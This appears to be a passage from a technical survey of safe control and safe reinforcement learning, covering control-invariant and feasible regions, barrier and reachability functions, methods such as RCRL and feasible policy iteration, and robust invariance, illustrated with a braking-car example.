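The region in which the optimal controller is actually safe contains a set that depends only on the dynamics and the imposed constraint, and is contained in a set that depends only on the dynamics and the real constraint. If a designer can make these two sets equal, the optimal controller is safe wherever safety is possible.

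### Some policy or every policy

Control invariance requires that some action keep the state in the set, whereas endless feasibility requires that every policy permitted by the imposed constraint do so. The difference matters because the permitted policy that optimises the objective may take the state out of the set.

The ten-step constraint on the car is an example. A controller that minimises $a^2$ coasts at 20 m/s until it is too late to stop in time, so no starting distance is enough. A controller that minimises speed brakes fully from the start and needs only 21 m. Both controllers are optimal for their own objectives and obey the same imposed constraint. For the first, $X_{\text{edls}}(\pi^*)$ contains no state in which the car is moving at 20 m/s, and for the second it contains every such state in $S^*$.

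An even simpler imposed constraint requires only that the current state be in $S^*$. The initially feasible region is then $S^*$, which is control invariant. But the constraint does not restrict the next state, so it allows any action, including coasting at the boundary. The endlessly feasible region therefore contains only the states in which the car has already stopped. Requiring the next state to be in $S^*$ as well makes the two regions equal.

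Yang and colleagues define the maximum endlessly feasible region as the union of the endlessly feasible regions of all possible imposed constraints, and prove that it contains exactly the states from which some policy satisfies the real constraint forever. This region therefore equals $S^*$, even though its definition refers to every permitted policy and the definition of $S^*$ only to some policy.

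Every endlessly feasible region is control invariant, because each of its states has at least one permitted policy, and every permitted policy keeps the state in the region. Conversely, let $S$ be any control-invariant set inside the constraint set, and suppose the constraint requires the current and next states to be in $S$. Each state in $S$ has an action that keeps the next state in $S$. The constraint forbids all other actions, so every permitted policy stays in $S$, and $S$ is the endlessly feasible region of this constraint. The endlessly feasible regions are thus exactly the control-invariant sets inside the constraint set, and their union is $S^*$.

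In practice, $X_{\text{edls}}$ is hard to compute directly, because the definition refers to every permitted policy at every future step. Designers therefore look for constraints with $X_{\text{edls}} = X_{\text{init}}$, a property that some of the MPC literature calls strong feasibility. For this to hold, $X_{\text{init}}$ must be control invariant and must lie inside $S^*$. (Since $X_{\text{init}}$ always lies inside the constraint set, the second condition follows from the first.)

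These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, as the car example shows. If the car's speed never exceeds 20 m/s, a pointwise constraint with $n = 20$ gives $X_{\text{init}} = S^*$. But when the car is 22.9 m from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s, the controller may coast for one step and plan to brake fully for the other nineteen. This plan brings the car exactly to the obstacle at 1 m/s, which the constraint allows. After the first step, the car has 20.9 m left but needs 21 m to stop. An objective that favours braking as late as possible would select this plan. With $n = 21$, the constraint rules it out, and the two regions are equal.

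Yang and colleagues give two constraints that always make both regions equal to $S^*$. The first imposes the real constraint over an infinite horizon, which takes infinitely many inequalities. The second requires $h(x_{0|t}) \le 0$ and $x_{1|t} \in S^*$, so using it requires already knowing $S^*$, the set the designer is looking for. Smaller invariant sets are easier to find. A valid barrier function makes both regions equal to the set where $B(x) \le 0$, and a control-invariant terminal set makes them equal to $I_N$. The shifted-plan proof establishes the second equality because it starts from any permitted plan, not just the optimal one.

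### Weaker and stricter constraints

Call one imposed constraint weaker than another if every policy that satisfies the other at a given state also satisfies it. As long as neither is stricter than the real constraint over an infinite horizon, Yang and colleagues prove that

$$X_{\text{edls}}^{\text{weaker}} \subseteq X_{\text{edls}}^{\text{stricter}} \subseteq S^* \subseteq X_{\text{init}}^{\text{stricter}} \subseteq X_{\text{init}}^{\text{weaker}}.$$

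A weaker constraint permits more policies. More states then have at least one permitted policy, so the initially feasible region grows. But the endlessly feasible region shrinks, because its guarantee has to hold for the additional policies too. Loosening a constraint to make the planning problem solvable in more states therefore leaves fewer states where the guarantee holds.

With the pointwise constraint and $n = 5$, the planning problem for a car at 20 m/s has a solution at distances of 9 m or more, and the endlessly feasible region contains every safe car with a speed of up to 4 m/s. With $n = 10$, the minimum distance rises to 15.5 m and the maximum speed to 9 m/s. With $n = 21$, they rise to 21 m and 20 m/s.

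The ordering need not hold for constraints that are stricter than the real one. Requiring a two-second gap at every future step raises the smallest endlessly feasible distance at 20 m/s from 21 m to 40 m, which makes the region smaller. A stricter constraint can also make the region larger. Suppose again that a system moves from $a$ to $b$ or $c$ and then stays there, and that all three states satisfy the real constraint. If the designer forbids $c$ only as the current state, the system may still move from $a$ to $c$, where the planning problem has no solution, so $a$ is not endlessly feasible. If the designer also forbids $c$ as the next state, the only permitted move from $a$ is to $b$, and $a$ becomes endlessly feasible.

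When a constraint is too strict, the planning problem can be unsolvable even though the system is not in danger. For the braking car, Yang and colleagues try several safety indices, including $\phi = 0.12 - d^2 + 5v$, which violates the design rule for an invariant set. At 7.9 m and 10 m/s, the planning problem has a solution. After one step of full braking it has none, because even braking fully again would raise $\phi$ to about 4.1. The car could still stop with 2.4 m to spare, but the controller needs a backup rule for choosing an action, which the constraint does not provide.

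### Planning and learning on the braking car

Yang and colleagues compared MPC and RL controllers on the braking car under pointwise constraints, barriers, safety indices and a reachability constraint. To map the feasible regions, they ran the controller from every state on a plot of distance against speed and recorded whether the planning problem stayed solvable. For MPC, a numerical solver computed each plan online. The RL controllers had a policy network and a value network, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons.

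The MPC results for horizons from 2 to 10 follow the ordering above. With $n = 2$, many cars that start inside the maximal feasible region crash. At 5 m/s, for example, a controller that minimises $a^2$ coasts until less than 1 m is left, although stopping takes 1.5 m. As the horizon grows, the controller's endlessly feasible region expands and the initially feasible region shrinks, and at $n = 10$ both almost match the maximal region. This close match depends on the car's speed, since ten steps of full braking can stop it only from 10 m/s or less.

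For barriers of the form $B = -d + kv^2$, the coefficient $k$ determines how early the controller brakes. With $k = 0.5$, the barrier requires a distance of 12.5 m at 5 m/s, about eight times the car's stopping distance, and the MPC controller brakes at once. With $k = 0.05$, it requires only 1.25 m, and the controller holds the car's speed for a while before braking. Yang and colleagues report that the initially and endlessly feasible regions coincide for every $k$ they tried, as the theory predicts for valid barriers. However, the one-step check in the previous section showed that the barrier with $k = 0.05$ is not quite valid in the stepped model, so the agreement for that coefficient can only be approximate.

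The RL experiments track a policy's feasible regions during training. Under the pointwise constraint with $n = 10$, the policy at iteration 10 has a small endlessly feasible region, and fast cars crash. Its initially feasible region is larger, because some of these crashes happen more than ten steps after the start. By iteration 10,000, both regions are close to those of the MPC controller. The endlessly feasible region grows throughout training. Yang and colleagues used feasible policy iteration (explained in the next section), and this growth agrees with a proof for that method.

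Early in training, the gap between the initially feasible region and the endlessly feasible region depended strongly on the imposed constraint. Under the barrier constraint, the two regions were nearly equal from the start. Under the safety index and the reachability constraint, the policy at iteration 10 already had a large initially feasible region but a much smaller endlessly feasible one. Yang and colleagues explain that these two constraints only require the next state to stay in the set, which even a bad policy can achieve from any state well inside it. The barrier constraint also limits how fast the margin may shrink, so a bad policy violates it much earlier. Counting the states in which a policy meets its imposed constraint may therefore greatly overestimate the policy's safety during training.

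### Steering around an obstacle

One formula gives the maximal region for the braking car. Yang and colleagues also tested a unicycle that must move forward past a round obstacle of radius 0.5 m. Its state is two position coordinates, speed and heading. The controller can change the speed by at most 1 m/s² and the heading by at most $\pi/4$ radians per second, and the reward is the forward coordinate. The plotted trajectories start at 1 m/s. At that speed the tightest turn has a radius of about 1.27 m, so the unicycle cannot swerve at the last moment.

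Under pointwise constraints, MPC behaved as it did on the car. With short horizons, some trajectories hit the obstacle. With longer ones, the endlessly feasible region grew and the initially feasible region came closer to matching it. The barrier was $B = 0.7 - \rho - k\dot{\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the distance to the obstacle's centre and $\dot{\rho}$ its rate of change. Smaller values of $k$ gave larger regions, but still smaller than those of MPC with a long horizon. Some trajectories avoided the obstacle even though they started in states where the barrier constraint had no solution.

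There was no formula for the reachability function, so Yang and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate it together with the policy. The two regions of the trained policy were almost identical, much larger than those under the barrier, and close to those of MPC with a long horizon. The trained policy also avoids solving a long planning problem at every step. They present this as an advantage of learned feasibility functions over hand-made invariant sets. The comparison is fair to this barrier, which keeps the unicycle at least 0.2 m further from the obstacle than necessary whenever the distance is not changing. But the exact reachability function is itself a barrier, so the experiment is stronger evidence for learning the function than against using barriers.

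## Learning a feasible region with reinforcement learning

A planner can impose a constraint for ten steps by writing ten inequalities, but imposing it at every future step takes infinitely many, $h(x_0) \le 0$, $h(x_1) \le 0$, and so on. Reinforcement learning handles a similar problem when it estimates a return, which is a sum of infinitely many rewards. A learner can estimate the return from single steps because the value of a state under a policy is the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the next state. A feasibility function applies this idea to safety by replacing the infinitely many inequalities with one number per state. The number is at or below zero if the policy never violates the constraint from that state, and positive otherwise.

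### Three functions for the same region

Let $c(x)$ be 1 if $x$ violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. Let $N(x)$ be the number of steps from $x$ until the first violation under a given policy, with $\gamma^{N} = 0$ if there is none. Each of the three functions below identifies the policy's feasible region and satisfies a recursion that relates its value at a state $x$ to its value at the next state $x'$.

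| Function | Value $F(x)$ | Recursion |
|---|---|---|
| Cost value function | $\sum_t \gamma^t c(x_t)$ | $F(x) = c(x) + \gamma F(x')$ |
| Reachability function | $\max_t h(x_t)$ | $F(x) = \max\{h(x), F(x')\}$ |
| Constraint decay function | $\gamma^{N(x)}$ | $F(x) = c(x) + (1 - c(x))\,\gamma F(x')$ |

To learn one of these functions, a program observes a step from $x$ to $x'$, evaluates the right-hand side of the function's equation with its current network, and moves the network's output at $x$ towards the result. The update does not require a model of the dynamics $f$.

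For the car that brakes at a constant 5 m/s² from 20 m/s, the functions have these values at $\gamma = 0.99$ (a car past the obstacle counts as violating the constraint at every later step):

| Distance | What happens | Cost value | Reachability | Constraint decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | Stops 9 m short | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| 40 m | First violation at step 35, stops 1 m past | 70.3 | 1 | 0.703 |
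| 30 m | First violation at step 20, stops 11 m past | 81.8 | 11 | 0.818 |

All three functions separate the safe start from the other two starts. The reachability function also gives the margin in metres, on both sides of the boundary. The other two functions are zero throughout the feasible region, so they do not distinguish a car with 9 m to spare from one with 9 cm.

### What discounting does to the boundary

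Because the undiscounted recursion for the reachability function also has wrong solutions, Yu and colleagues train on a discounted version, which they take from *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019):

$$F(x) = (1-\gamma)h(x) + \gamma \max\{h(x), F(x')\}.$$

If two candidate functions differ by at most $e$, their right-hand sides differ by at most $\gamma e$. Because of this property, called contraction, repeated updates converge to the same solution from any starting function, but that solution is no longer the worst value of $h$.

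Suppose a state has $h = -1$ and its successor stays at $h = 0.1$ forever. The policy violates the constraint one step from now, so the state's true value is 0.1. In the discounted recursion, the successor has value 0.1 and the state has value $-(1-\gamma) + 0.1\gamma$. This is 0.089 at $\gamma = 0.99$, which is correctly positive, but −0.01 at $\gamma = 0.9$, so the learner wrongly classifies the state as safe.

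The error always goes in this direction. Unrolling the recursion gives

$$F(x_0) = \sup_{T \ge 0}\left[h(x_0) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^t\big(h(x_t) - h(x_{t-1})\big)\right].$$

For each $T$, the bracket is a weighted average of $h(x_0), \dots, h(x_T)$, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Discounting can make an unsafe state look safe, but not the reverse.

For the car, $h = -d$ rises at each step by the distance covered, so the formula simply discounts the metres still to come. Under full braking from 20 m/s, this moves the boundary as follows:

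| $\gamma$ | Smallest distance classified as safe | Value at 15 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.9 m | −4.1 |
| 0.99 | 19.5 m | 4.5 |
| 0.999 | 20.8 m | 5.8 |
| 1 | 21 m | 6 |

With $\gamma = 0.9$, even a perfectly trained network would classify the car at 15 m as safe, although it is certain to crash. A discount factor closer to 1 reduces this error but slows learning, because each round of updates is only guaranteed to remove a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the remaining gap between the current estimate and the value it converges to.

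Discounting does not move the boundary of the other two functions. Their terms are never negative, so a single violation, however late, keeps the value above zero. But a trained network rarely outputs exactly zero, so the learner has to treat every value below some cut-off as safe, and a late violation can leave the value below it. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a cut-off of 0.01, a learner using the constraint decay function misses violations more than 43 steps away, since $0.9^{43}$ is about 0.0108 and $0.9^{44}$ about 0.0097.

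In *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Yang, Zheng and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.99$ and a cut-off of 0.1, which together can detect violations up to 229 steps ahead. This is more than enough for a car that can stop in 20 steps. They justify the cut-off by assuming, as Thomas and colleagues do, that an unavoidable violation occurs within some fixed number of steps. If that number exceeds 229, the method needs a smaller cut-off or a larger $\gamma$.

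The theory requires a feasibility function whose recursion is a contraction and whose non-positive values mark exactly the feasible region. The cost value function and the constraint decay function meet both conditions, but the reachability function does not. Its recursion is a contraction only with discounting, which makes the region wrong.

### Reachability constrained reinforcement learning

The program can learn $F$ for a fixed policy to find where that policy is safe. To get a better policy, it has to use $F$ while also maximizing reward. Yu and colleagues point out that the safest action is necessary only on the boundary of the feasible region. If the program chose the action with the smallest $F$ everywhere, the car would be safe, but it would brake as hard as it can even a kilometre from the obstacle.

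In reachability constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL), the policy should maximise the return subject to $F^\pi(x) \le 0$ from starting states inside $S^*$. From starting states outside $S^*$, no policy can satisfy the constraint, so the policy should minimise the worst violation.

The method does not need to know $S^*$ in advance. It gives each state its own Lagrange multiplier $\lambda(x) \ge 0$, a price on constraint violation, and looks for a policy that minimises

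$$\mathbb{E}\left[-V^\pi(x) + \lambda(x)F^\pi(x)\right]$$

over the starting states while the multipliers try to maximise it. Where some policy makes $F^\pi(x) \le 0$, the price can settle at a finite value. Outside $S^*$, $F^\pi(x)$ is positive whatever the policy does, so the price keeps rising until it reaches a cap, and the reward hardly matters there any more. The multipliers thus sort the states as a by-product of the optimisation. Yu and colleagues prove that the policy approaches the solution of the original problem as the cap goes to infinity, provided that both problems have a unique solution.

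At each training step, the program takes an action and then makes four updates:

1. The network for the return moves towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state.
2. The network for $F$ moves towards the right-hand side of the discounted recursion.
3. The policy changes to raise the return and lower $\lambda F$.
4. The multiplier network raises $\lambda$ where $F$ is positive and lowers it where $F$ is negative.

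The convergence proof requires these updates to run at different speeds. The value networks learn fastest, so the policy is nearly constant while they learn, and the multipliers learn slowest. The proof also assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and constraint values, smooth function approximators, and at least one policy that is safe from every starting state in $S^*$. Under these assumptions, the policy converges with probability 1 to a local optimum. If the starting states cover all of $S^*$, any policy that satisfies the constraint has $S^*$ as its feasible region, because the constraint applies at every state of $S^*$.

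The proof shows that the discounted recursion converges, but it then treats the limit as the undiscounted reachability function without showing that the two are equal. For the car at $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit permits 19.5 m at 20 m/s, but 21 m is necessary. The theorem therefore supports only the claim that the policy satisfies the discounted constraint.

Yu and colleagues note that their experiments also depart from their theory by using continuous states, neural networks without known smoothness bounds, and learning rates that only roughly follow the required schedule. They also built a version that learns from complete runs, training $F$ on the largest $h$ recorded in the rest of each run. This removes the discounting error but counts only violations before the run ends, after at most 1,000 steps.

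The simplest test was a double integrator, a point moving along a line, with a controller that sets its acceleration within ±0.5. The system has only two state variables, so a numerical solver can compute its largest feasible region, and the learned region matched it closely. An MPC controller with a barrier constraint had a smaller region.

In a harder test, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle in a vertical plane while keeping its altitude between 0.5 and 1.5. Parts of the circle lie outside this band, so perfect tracking would violate the constraint. Over five runs, RCRL learned to fly without violations and tracked the circle accurately within the band. A learner with a barrier constraint was also safe, but it only flew back and forth horizontally. A learner with a hand-tuned safety index flew above the upper limit. Two other learners, one that limited the expected total cost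 and one that subtracted a penalty from the reward, earned higher returns by violating the constraint.

The largest tests used Safety Gym, a benchmark in which simulated robots move to a goal past obstacles. The learner received 76 sensor readings for two simple robots and 112 for a four-legged one with 12 control inputs. In the training curves, RCRL had the best record of satisfying the constraint, with comparable or better returns. $S^*$ is not known for these tasks, so the curves cannot show how close the learned region came to it. RCRL also violated the constraint more often early in training, which Yu and colleagues attribute to its exploring along the region's boundary.

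### Feasible policy iteration

RCRL's safety guarantee holds only once training has converged. Yang and colleagues argue that Lagrangian methods guarantee nothing about the intermediate policies, whose returns and constraint violations may oscillate. They propose feasible policy iteration (FPI), which in theory improves the policy at every iteration.

Let $X^\pi$ be the feasible region of the current policy. One iteration has three steps:

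1. Compute $V^\pi$, the return from each state.
2. Compute $F^\pi$ and read off $X^\pi$.
3. Update the policy. In a state inside $X^\pi$, choose the action that maximises $r(x,u) + \gamma V^\pi(x')$ among those that lead to another state in $X^\pi$. In a state outside $X^\pi$, choose the action that minimises $F^\pi(x')$ and ignore the reward.

The region cannot shrink, because from any state in $X^\pi$ the new policy stays in $X^\pi$, where every state satisfies the constraint. The region also gains every state outside $X^\pi$ that satisfies the constraint and has some action leading into $X^\pi$, because the update picks such an action there. FPI therefore grows the region at least as fast as the inner method would starting from $X^\pi$.

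Suppose the car starts with the policy that brakes at 5 m/s², which needs 41 m to stop from 20 m/s. If the car starts 40 m away at that speed, it crashes. One step of full braking takes it to 38 m and 19 m/s, and braking at 5 m/s² from there needs only 37.05 m, so the first update adds the starting state (40 m, 20 m/s) to the region.

At 30 m, no single action reaches the old region, so the update with the constraint decay function picks an action that delays the crash as long as possible. Every braking rate between about 7.6 and 10 m/s² delays it equally, because the function counts whole steps. If the program breaks ties in favour of harder braking, the new policy brakes fully everywhere outside the old region, and a single update yields the whole maximal feasible region. Systems without one action that is best everywhere need more iterations.

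The general proof compares functions instead of sets. Replacing the old action with one that minimises $F^\pi(x')$ cannot increase the right-hand side of the recursion. Starting from $F^\pi$ and applying the new policy's recursion repeatedly therefore gives a non-increasing sequence that converges to the new policy's feasibility function. This function is no larger than $F^\pi$ at any state. The same argument, with the inequalities reversed and restricted to $X^\pi$, shows that the new policy's return is at least as high as the old policy's at every state in $X^\pi$.

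Yang and colleagues also bound the speed of convergence. With $F^*$ the smallest feasibility function that any policy can achieve,

$$\max_x |F^{\pi_k}(x) - F^*(x)| \le \gamma^k \max_x |F^{\pi_0}(x) - F^*(x)|.$$

With the constraint decay function, the region is complete within 1,000 iterations for a deterministic system with 1,000 states. In such a system, a policy that ever violates the constraint does so within 999 steps, because the system repeats itself once it returns to an earlier state. Any state in $S^*$ from which the policy still fails must therefore have a value of at least $\gamma^{999}$. After $k$ iterations, the bound allows a value of at most $\gamma^k$, so no such state remains after 1,000 iterations.

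The bound for the return is weaker. It covers only states in the initial policy's feasible region, and it compares the return with the best return achievable by a policy confined to that region. A randomly chosen initial policy may have no feasible region. But any later policy can be treated as the initial one, so the bound becomes more useful as the region grows.

All these results assume finitely many states and actions, deterministic dynamics and exact tables for $V$, $F$ and the policy. For continuous problems, Yang and colleagues combine FPI with soft actor-critic (SAC), an RL algorithm that trains networks for the return and for a randomised policy. Another network estimates the constraint decay function for each state and action. When its output is below 0.1, the policy is trained to maximise the return minus a logarithmic penalty that grows without limit as the output approaches 0.1.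 Otherwise, the policy is trained to reduce the output. The penalty is meant to keep the policy inside the estimated region at every update, but the proof of monotone growth does not apply to networks with errors.

The tests of FPI covered twelve tasks. On four grid worlds, which are small enough for tabular methods, FPI quickly reached zero violations and the best return, while a Lagrangian method learned more slowly and oscillated. Four others were control tasks: following another vehicle, keeping a lane, swinging up a pendulum and flying a quadrotor. An MPC controller with a long horizon served as a near-optimal reference. Each cell in the next table gives the percentage of test runs with a violation, followed by the return, scaled so that 0 matches the MPC controller and −1 matches random actions.

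| Method | Following | Lane keeping | Pendulum | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPI with SAC | 0%, −0.01 | 0%, −0.25 | 0%, −0.10 | 0%, −0.03 |
| SAC with Lagrange multiplier | 0%, −0.20 | 0%, −0.22 | 0%, −0.59 | 8.9%, −5.81 |
| SAC with hand-made barrier | 4.2%, −0.07 | 0%, −3.84 | 8.7%, −1.34 | 31.1%, −28.43 |
| CPO | 4.2%, 0.17 | 100%, −17.56 | 0%, −0.04 | 0%, −0.06 |
| PPO with Lagrange multiplier | 2.8%, −1.54 | 8.7%, −0.36 | 2.9%, −0.62 | 100%, −94.34 |

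FPI was the only method with no violations on any of the four tasks, though another safe method earned slightly more reward on two of them. The barrier learner's violations may be due to its hand-made barriers as much as to the method. The percentages also suggest that the tests were small, since they fit averages over three training runs with 24, 23, 23 and 15 starting states on the four tasks respectively. Even if the 24 starting states had been chosen at random, a policy with no violations in 24 runs could still, at 95% confidence, fail from up to 12% of starting states.

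On four Safety Gym tasks, FPI had near-zero violations and a return comparable to or higher than the other methods. The paper is from 2023 and its baselines are older, so the results are better evidence about the update rule than about how FPI compares with current methods.

### Goals, graded violations and stored data

FPI can take a long time to find any feasible region. Suppose the network starts with an output of 0.5 at a state from which the policy is always safe. Each exact update multiplies the output by 0.99, so the output takes 161 updates to fall below the cut-off of 0.1. A real network's updates also contain errors.

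*Feasible Reachable Policy Iteration* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) speeds this up for tasks that have a goal. Its function equals $\gamma^{N_g}$ if the policy reaches the goal after $N_g$ steps without violating the constraint first, $-\gamma^{N_c}$ if it violates the constraint after $N_c$ steps without reaching the goal first, and zero if it does neither. Positive values are good here, contrary to the convention used so far. The updates follow FPI, except that the policy maximises the function outside the region and the region contains only the states with positive values. A run that reaches the goal without a violation shows in finitely many steps that its starting state has a positive value, so positive values can spread backwards from the goal without waiting for an estimate to decay to zero.

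In the vehicle-following task, FPI showed no feasible region until 75,000 iterations, while the new method had one at 5,000. For the quadrotor, FPI took 150,000 iterations, and the new method again had a region at 5,000. On four Safety Gym tasks, violations were again near zero. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that tasks such as vehicle following have no natural goal, so an engineer must invent one, and performance depends on that choice.

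The speed comes with a weaker guarantee, because the definition covers only the steps up to the goal. If the goal were "be within 5 m of the obstacle", a car that arrives there at 20 m/s would count as a success, even though it could not stop within 5 m. The region is therefore an infinite-horizon feasible region only if a controller can keep the system safe after it reaches the goal.

The constraint decay function treats a violation of one millimetre like one of ten metres. Hao and colleagues replace the indicator $c(x)$ with a score $s(x)$ between 0 and 1 that grows with the size of the violation and combines several constraints:

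$$F(x) = s(x) + \gamma(1 - s(x))\,\mathbb{E}[F(x')].$$

$F$ becomes the constraint decay function when the score is so sensitive that any violation counts almost fully. When the score is very insensitive, $F$ is approximately proportional to the discounted sum of violation sizes, much like a cost value function. With exact scores, $F$ is zero precisely on the policy's feasible region.

The policy update computes one direction that raises the return and another that lowers the risk $F$, averaged over starting states. If the two directions conflict, the update removes from each the part that opposes the other and combines the rest. With exact gradients, smooth objectives and a small enough step, each update raises the return and lowers the average risk. This guarantee is weaker than FPI's monotone growth of the feasible region, since the average risk can fall even while some states drop out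 of the region. But it applies directly to policies with continuous parameters, for which FPI has no proof.

Beyond the braking tests described earlier, Hao and colleagues report low violation rates and competitive returns on four nonlinear control benchmarks. RCRL and FPI both came from one group at Tsinghua University. Hao and colleagues work at other institutions, so their results are some independent evidence that learning a feasibility function is useful.

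All these methods collect new data as the policy changes. Offline RL instead learns from a fixed set of recorded data, which avoids crashes during training. To find the maximal feasible region, the learner must look for the action with the lowest $F(x')$. A network can easily assign too low a value to an action that is not in the data, and taking the minimum favours such errors. An online learner would eventually try the action and see the violation, but an offline learner cannot, so its region may be too large unless it considers only actions that the data support.

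*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the one offline method that Qin and colleagues list among those based on reachability functions. As its title indicates, it uses feasibility to guide a diffusion model, a network that generates outputs by gradually removing noise.

### From a learned function to an invariant set

The main objection to all these methods is that their theorems assume exact functions, but the programs use approximations. The states where an approximate network outputs zero or less need not form a control-invariant set, and a violation may be unavoidable from some of them. Hao and colleagues face a similar problem even without training error. They smooth the violation score to give it useful gradients, which makes $F$ slightly positive even on safe states, so they draw the boundary at a small positive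 value. In the braking task, the resulting contour follows the reference boundary over most, but not all, of the state space.

A stricter cut-off can exclude every unsafe state, but the remaining states may still not form a control-invariant set. If the network's error in estimating the undiscounted $F^*$ is never more than 0.5 m, every state with an output of −0.5 or less is in $S^*$. Suppose the output is 0.5 m too low at 20 m/s and 0.5 m too high at 19 m/s, with the error changing linearly in between. The cut-off then requires at least 21 m at 20 m/s and 20 m at 19 m/s. From 21 m and 20 m/s, full braking leads to 19 m and 19 m/s, which is safe but fails the test. Every gentler action also leads to a state that fails. A controller that must keep the output at or below the cut-off therefore has no action left, although the car can still stop.

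Training does not provide the error bound either. It reduces the average error over the states the learner visits, and a policy that has become safe rarely visits states just outside the boundary.

A proof has to show that the network itself is a valid barrier function with $\alpha = 1$, so the methods for verifying neural barriers apply. Vertovec and colleagues divide the state space into pieces and have verified only small systems. The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With ten pieces per axis, a system with 36 state variables, like the four-legged robot of Oh and colleagues, needs $10^{36}$ pieces. Splitting only where the bounds are too loose reduces this number but does not remove the growth.

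Comparing a learned region with a known one has similar limits. RCRL's region matched the numerical solution in two dimensions. Yang and colleagues plotted the regions that FPI learned for their control tasks, which had two to six state variables, and the learned regions gradually approached the maximal ones. Agreement in a plot is good evidence that a method learns roughly the right region, but it can hide small errors at the boundary. For the Safety Gym robots, a verifier would also need a model that predicts the next sensor readings, which a model-free learner does not have.

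Checking one state at a time takes much less computation than checking the whole state space. A program can simulate the learned policy from the current state and see whether it reaches a small set known to be safe, as Yun and colleagues do with their backup policy. The amount of computation depends on the length of the simulation and not on the volume of the state space, so the check remains practical when the state has many dimensions. As long as the simulation is accurate, an error in the learned function can make the controller reject a safe action but not accept an unsafe one.

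## Invariant sets under model error and during exploration

Simulating a backup policy protects a system only if the simulation matches reality. Suppose the designer of the example car assumes that the brakes deliver 10 m/s², but they deliver only 8 m/s² on a wet road. A controller that relies on the set $d \ge D(v)$ may wait until the car is 21 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s and then brake fully. The car hits the obstacle in the 15th step, at 8.8 m/s. To prevent this, the designer can look for a set in which the car stays safe for every braking strength within a stated range.

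### One action for every disturbance

Write the dynamics as $x' = f(x, u, w)$, where the disturbance $w$ can take any value in a bounded set $W$. A set $S$ is robust control invariant if

$$\text{for every } x \in S \text{ there is a } u \in U(x) \text{ with } f(x, u, w) \in S \text{ for every } w \in W.$$

The controller chooses $u$ before observing $w$, so one action has to work for all disturbances. The definition gives unlikely disturbances the same weight as likely ones, unlike the probabilistic constraints of the next section.

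For the car, let $w$ be the fraction of the requested braking that the brakes deliver, between 0.8 and 1. In the worst case, each step of full braking removes only 0.8 m/s, and stopping from 20 m/s takes

$$0.1(20 + 19.2 + \dots + 0.8) = 26 \text{ m}.$$

At this speed, the largest robust control-invariant set inside the constraint set therefore begins at 26 m instead of 21 m. The required distance grows quickly as the designer allows for weaker brakes:

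| Weakest full braking assumed (m/s²) | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required distance at 20 m/s (m) | 21 | 26 | 41 | 101 | 201 |

If the brakes may fail altogether, only stopped cars remain in the set.

For other systems, the set can become empty. An example is the earlier interval system with a disturbance added, $x' = 2x + u + w$, where $|u| \le 1$, $|x| \le 10$ and $|w| \le \bar{w}$. To keep the state in $[-c, c]$, the controller must be able to keep it there from a start at $c$, which requires $2c - 1 + \bar{w} \le c$, or $c \le 1 - \bar{w}$. The interval must also be wide enough to contain the disturbance, so $c \ge \bar{w}$. Both conditions can hold only if $\bar{w} \le 0.5$. The largest set is $[-1, 1]$ without a disturbance, $[-0.8, 0.8]$ for $\bar{w} = 0.2$ and $[-0.5, 0.5]$ for $\bar{w} = 0.5$. If a more cautious assumption raises $\bar{w}$ even slightly above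 0.5, the set is empty.

The order of "there is" and "for every" in the definition matters. With $\bar{w} = 0.6$, a controller that saw each disturbance before acting could hold the state in $[-0.4, 0.4]$, but one that has to act first cannot hold it in any set.

When the disturbance is added to the next state, checking an action takes only one prediction. The designer shrinks $S$ by the largest disturbance and requires the next state predicted without the disturbance to lie in the smaller set. With $\bar{w} = 0.2$, the prediction must lie in $[-0.6, 0.6]$. In *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning in Power Systems*, Tabas and Zhang (2021) use this smaller set to describe the safe actions in each state.

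### Exploring without leaving the known region

An agent that learns its model while acting can collect data only where it already knows how to stay safe, but it needs data to enlarge that region.

Suppose the brakes have a fixed but unknown strength between 8 and 10 m/s². At 20 m/s, the agent must at first stay at least 26 m away. Braking hard once, from well beyond that distance, reveals the true strength. If it is 10 m/s², the agent can safely move the boundary to 21 m. This works because the brakes have the same strength in every state. If braking could differ arbitrarily from state to state, a test at 30 m would reveal nothing about braking at 22 m.

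The agent also needs a safe region to start from. In *Approximate Dynamic Programming For Linear Systems with State and Input Constraints*, Chakrabarty, Quirynen and colleagues (2019) learn a controller for a linear system $x' = Ax + Bu$ with unknown $A$. They assume that the designer knows $B$ and already has a stabilising controller and an ellipsoid in which that controller respects the constraints. Their algorithm then updates the controller and the ellipsoid together.

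How far can an agent enlarge its region without ever risking a violation? Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, answer with a theory built on two objects:

- An uncertain model $\hat{f}$ gives a set of possible next states for each state-action pair. It is well calibrated if this set always contains the true next state.
- A feasible zone $Z$ is a set of state-action pairs whose states all satisfy the constraint. Every next state that $\hat{f}$ allows from a pair in $Z$ must also appear in $Z$ with at least one action.

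A feasible zone contains state-action pairs because the agent needs to know which actions it may try in each state. For example, if a car's brakes can decelerate it by at least 8 m/s², the largest feasible zone includes full braking at 20 m/s and 26 m from an obstacle, but not coasting in that state. The states that appear in a feasible zone form a robust control-invariant set, with model error as the disturbance.

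Yang and colleagues prove that a zone that is already the largest possible under one model can grow only if the next model rules out some next state for a state-action pair outside the zone. The agent collects its data inside the zone, so it needs an assumption that relates those data to pairs outside. They assume Lipschitz continuity, meaning that the distance between two next states is at most $L$ times the distance between the state-action pairs that lead to them.

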